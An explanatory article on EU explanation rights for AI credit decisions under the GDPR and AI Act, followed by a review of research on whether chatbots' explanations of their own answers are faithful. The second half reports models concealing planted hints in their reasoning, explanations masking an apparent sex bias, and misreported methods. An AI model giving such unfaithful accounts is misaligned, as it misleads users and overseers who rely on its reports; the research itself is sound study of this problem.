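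The second letter would be just as plausible if it were false. If the applicant had really been refused the contract because of her postcode, nothing in the letter would show it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Many of these fall under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring. Three articles matter most once such a system is on the market.

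**Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the business that used the system. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it mainly covers decisions in which a human took a real part. The bank employee who weighs a score against payslips would have to explain a refusal that the GDPR right probably doesn't cover. But the employee might comply by saying that the score was one of three reasons, without explaining the score itself.

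Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to follow a written plan for monitoring the system's performance after sale. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a standard template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can now fit the plan to their own organisation, but regulators will find it harder to compare lenders' monitoring.

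Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a credit model could qualify. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the deadline ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the incident. Providers can report only the discrimination they notice, so reporting will depend heavily on how well they monitor their systems under Article 72.

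### Which duties apply now

The 2026 amendment moved the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not the chapter that contains Articles 72, 73 and 86.

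This has led to conflicting dates. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The later date is probably right in practice. Under the amended Article 111, the Act binds the operators of a high-risk system launched before the new date only if they significantly change its design afterwards, and every credit model now in use was launched before that date.

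| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | An explanation of a fully automated decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people they are dealing with AI; marking generated content | Applies; the extra time for marking by older systems ended on 2 December |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation from the business that used a high-risk system | Not postponed by name; in practice from 2 December 2027 |
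| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Monitoring after sale; reports of serious incidents | The same |
| AI Act requirements for high-risk systems | Logs, documentation, human oversight and more | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

The exemption for older systems could last much longer than the postponement. A private lender that launches a model in November 2027 can keep using it without an Article 86 duty for as long as the design stays essentially the same, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Lenders regularly retrain credit models on new data, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change. The GDPR right to an explanation has no exemption for older systems.

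### Features outside the high-risk class

Most of the consumer features that have caused public complaints, including search summaries, notification summaries and general-purpose chatbots, are not on the Annex III list. A person falsely described by one of these features therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The Munich publishers had to rely on ordinary civil law. As Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, the transparency duties in Article 50 apply to these features whatever their risk class, but they require only that users be told AI is involved.

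Annex III covers only part of some products. It includes systems that place targeted job advertisements but does not mention housing advertisements, so Meta might owe high-risk duties only for the job advertisements. Credit scoring is on the list, but McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes an exception for fraud detection. A customer refused because a model flagged possible fraud could therefore ask for an explanation only under the GDPR. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, also excludes from the biometric category systems that classify people by age or gender for advertising.

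The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on classification, so a lender can't avoid the high-risk class by adding an employee to the process. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, but not if they profile people, as credit-scoring systems do.

### What a regulator can verify

With good logs, a regulator could confirm that the scoring agency used the four facts in its second letter, that the score was 44, and which version of the model produced it. The logs would not show that the bill mattered most. Technical documents describe what the developer intended and tested. They are useful for finding a forbidden input, but they don't prove that the live system behaves as described.

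A regulator with access to the model could run a much better test by entering the applicant's data without the unpaid bill and checking whether the score rises to 56. If it rises only to 47, the letter is false. The regulator could also make the comparison the expert proposed in CK's case. If another customer with the same four facts scored 58 under the same version of the model, an undisclosed factor must have caused the difference. These tests work well for credit models, which normally give the same score for the same data. The answers from generative features vary, so a regulator needs a record of the original answer.

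Testing for bias also requires data on the groups involved. The 2026 amendment lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. The amendment does not require companies to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class.

Some regulators already have broad legal powers to obtain information. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems, preserve data and answer questions during inspections. It supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, along with systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. That should include Google's overviews and ChatGPT. But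 the AI Act sets no accuracy standard for an ordinary search summary or chatbot answer, so the office could obtain the records of a false statement and still have no breach to act on.

The duty to keep logs is among the requirements postponed to December 2027. Until then, what a regulator can reconstruct depends largely on what each company has chosen to store.

### Leverage or paperwork?

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, presents the right as a way to enforce other rights. People can't challenge discrimination or correct an error they don't know about. CK's case supports this. The expert's examples of the data behind her score included her address and sex, and a company that had to admit using a customer's sex would immediately face questions under equality law. The federation expects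 that a duty to explain will discourage discrimination, as the US Congress did before it.

BEUC also warns that without clear guidelines, Article 86 could become a "purely formal obligation". It wants businesses to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse an explanation. The warning is realistic, because a company can cheaply produce thousands of fluent letters that few recipients will be able to test. The cost of litigation also favours the company. CK's dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year, and more than five years passed between CK's win in the Austrian court and the EU judgment.

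Some evidence suggests that the right has force when a regulator supports it. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company nearly half a million euros for failing to properly explain its automated refusals of credit card applications. The violation was a missing explanation, which is much easier to prove than a false one. BEUC's paper, published 11 months after the judgment, cites no consumer who had used the ruling to reverse a decision. Such reversals might never become public, since a company can quietly approve the contract.

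The right will probably help people most when they were refused because of a simple mistake, such as someone else's debt on their record, since they can recognise the mistake without technical help. It will help much less against biased or invented reasons unless authorities check some explanations themselves. A data protection authority could take 200 explanation letters from one scoring company, rerun each case with the named factor changed, and publish how many of the explanations were true.

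## Whether a chatbot's account of its own answer can be trusted

A regulator can test the reasons given in a credit refusal letter by changing one fact in the application and running the model again. Researchers test chatbots' explanations in a similar way, by adding a hint to a question and checking whether it changes the answer. When it does, the model's explanation often doesn't mention the hint.

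### Three things that look like an explanation

A reasoning model writes **reasoning text** before its answer. This text can affect the answer because the model produces each new word from the text so far. At best, it shows the steps that led to the answer, but the model can also use information that it never writes down. Users usually don't see the full text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead.

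When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the model writes a new reply based on the conversation and any trace of its earlier processing that it can still use. That reply can range from naming the real factors behind the answer to giving a justification that anyone could have written for it.

Linked sources can show that a claim is true but not why the model made it, and in search answers they often don't support the claim. Many chatbot answers have no links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. About 31.9% of the chatbots' responses mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The published records may have lost some links that users saw, so the real gap could be smaller.

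### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues published an early test of whether a model's explanation of its own answer can be trusted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version, in which the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was the first option. Models then tended to choose the first option for a new question too. When asked to explain their choice, they generally gave reasons related to the subject of the question and did not mention the pattern.

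In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint about the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning text that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more honest.

Anthropic tested only two models, on exam questions with artificial hints. When a hint gives away the answer, a model has nothing to work out and can use the hint without writing anything down. A long calculation is harder to do without writing out the steps, so reasoning text may be more complete for difficult tasks.

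Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five written hints. Young then used two grading methods to check whether the reasoning text in these cases acknowledged the hint.

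| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude as grader | Acknowledged, keywords and other graders |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated marking system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
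| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The large disagreement about the professor probably comes from what each method counts. The keyword check counted any mention of a professor's or expert's view, while the Claude grader assessed whether the reasoning depended on it. For example, a model could write that a professor favours option C, appear to work through the question independently, and arrive at C. Nobody labelled a sample by hand to check which method was more accurate.

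Some unacknowledged cases may have had nothing to do with the hint. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to first place, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If unrelated switches were equally common with the "earlier conversation" hint, they would account for 186 of its 650 cases. The acknowledgement rate for the other 464 would then be about 50%.

The results also depend on how the hints are worded. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced its answers, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model and the grading may also have differed. An acknowledgement rate is therefore a poor guide to how honest a model's explanations are in general, but every model tested left out some influences.

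Users who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a keyword search of nearly the same cases, which found the hint in the reasoning text but not in the answer 55.4% of the time. The hint appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the hint in its answers but mentioned it in its reasoning text 93% of the time. Nobody had asked the models to list their influences, so a short answer that omits the hint isn't necessarily deceptive, but the reader can't tell from it that the hint had an effect.

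Hints are also common in ordinary use, for example when patients tell a chatbot what illness they think they have. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI tested whether another model could tell from the reasoning text that such a suggestion had influenced the answer. The influence was easier to detect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which more often wrote that the patient had proposed a diagnosis and that the evidence confirmed it. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the patient's idea but presented its conclusion as based on the clinical evidence alone.

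On moral questions the result was reversed, and GPT-5.5 acknowledged the user's suggested answer more often. Sol's reasoning was also shorter on these questions, which explains much of the gap. On average, OpenAI found the two models' reasoning about equally informative, and more informative than their actions and answers alone. The reasoning is more useful to the company than to its users, who normally don't see all of it.

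### Explanations that help predict a model's behaviour

An explanation can leave out one influence and still tell the reader something useful about how the model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by asking 18 models to make predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the second model's mistakes that the explanation removed:

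share of mistakes removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the second model was right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removed 9 of every 30 mistakes, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the actual reduction ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models can draw on some information about how they decide.

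However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five of the predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle go straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

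Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal like this could be due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. If the pattern is real, the explanation hid a bias that nobody could have detected from the first answer. Most misleading explanations probably did not hide this kind of bias. In the income-prediction task, they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex or race changed.

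Each task in this study had two possible answers and a short list of facts, which made the criteria easier to state. The results may not apply to a long answer about a legal dispute, where hundreds of details could matter.

### Asking a model why

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added two numbers and found that the model's explanation did not match what it had done. The model estimated the total along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the results. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits in columns and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that description from human writing, where it is the usual way to explain addition.

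People make similar mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares these results with experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes. This is a fair reason not to demand perfect self-knowledge from a chatbot, but it doesn't make the chatbot's reply better evidence. Organisations don't usually rely on a person's own account alone when a decision matters.

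Researchers disagree about whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The better predictions made from models' own explanations suggest that it does. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an experiment on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models guessed their own setting no better than they guessed other models'. The review also warns that a system can do well on standard tests of self-description without access to the internals of the model it describes.

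Training may make a chatbot's explanations of its own answers more reliable. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models could explain their own processing better than other models could explain it, even when the other models were more capable. Without this training, the ability was often missing. So a released chatbot's reply to "why did you say that?" could contain real self-knowledge, but the user can't tell which parts reflect it.

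### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for the causes of its answer, without relying on what it writes about itself. Much of this work concerns neurons, small units that become active in certain contexts and push the model towards certain words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace which neurons contribute to an output. Such a trace is useful only if people can work out what those neurons do.

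For years most researchers thought interpreting individual neurons was hopeless because each seemed to mix unrelated jobs. A 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since become much more optimistic. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job.

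A month later, Shone and Dunlap reported supporting evidence from Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to read, although the two subjects have little in common.

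This is progress, but a user would still need a short reason for one answer, such as "your suggested diagnosis tipped the balance". One obstacle is the number of neurons involved. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested how many neurons a model could do without. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply by a pseudonymous researcher, the model predicted text almost as well when it kept only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer.

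If such a model had 40 layers, it would still use 12,800 neurons for each token (a word or part of one), or about 2.6 million activations for a 200-token answer. The problem also grows with model size. According to the reply, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

Someone would then have to group these neurons, describe what each group does and check the description by switching the group off. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, so switching off one neuron would often prove little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several common methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random settings. Researchers therefore need to show that a method finds something in the trained model that it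 does not find in a random one.

Outsiders also can't inspect the internals of most leading chatbots. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that it is reasonable to expect some of the neuron results to apply to companies' private models, but that outsiders don't know whether they do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests uses that include detecting harmful text, steering a model's behaviour and helping auditors find hidden behaviours. These uses could make chatbots safer without telling users why a chatbot gave an answer.

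### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a chatbot shows its working for a sum and the working contains a mistake, a reader can catch it even if the model computed the sum another way. How useful such explanations are in practice depends on how often readers catch mistakes and how often a fluent explanation persuades them instead.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI. The researchers varied whether the AI was right and whether its response included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting details rather than describing how the model reached its answer. The table's first two results columns show how often participants answered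 correctly. The last two give estimates of their overall accuracy with an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming they would rely on it as much as they did in the experiment.

| Response included | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, AI right 50% of the time | Overall, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
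| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the chatbot is accurate, this improves overall results, mostly because people reject fewer correct answers. But they also catch fewer errors, which outweighs the benefit when a rare mistake could lead to the wrong medicine or a lost court case.

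Sources helped people catch errors, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. These sources were real and relevant, so the poorly matched links in some search answers would probably help less.

When the AI was wrong, participants also answered correctly more often if its explanation visibly contradicted itself (30.3%) than if it was consistent (16.7%). One false response, for example, stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 false explanations contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

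Palod and colleagues tested reasoning text directly, using science and mathematics problems that most participants couldn't solve. They showed each of five groups of 25 people a different kind of explanation, and the AI's answers were wrong half the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
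| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, but their own figures are more favorable. The text increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Presenting both sides led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. With samples that small, a seven-point gap between two groups could easily be due to chance, so the two-sided format needs a larger trial.

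Participants were also poor judges of which explanations described the model's process. A different model had written the one-sided argument after seeing the answer, but participants rated it helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI had reached that answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text.

In everyday use, people often don't check. Biswas and Lin found that users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to, though checks made elsewhere wouldn't appear in the records. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" counts as checking in that study, but it only produces more text from the same system.

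Users can get better evidence by running a small version of the hint experiment. Someone who suggested a diagnosis could switch off memory, open a new chat and describe the same symptoms without the suggestion. Because answers vary, they could repeat this a few times. If the chatbot usually reaches a different conclusion, the suggestion probably influenced the original answer, whatever reason the chatbot gave.
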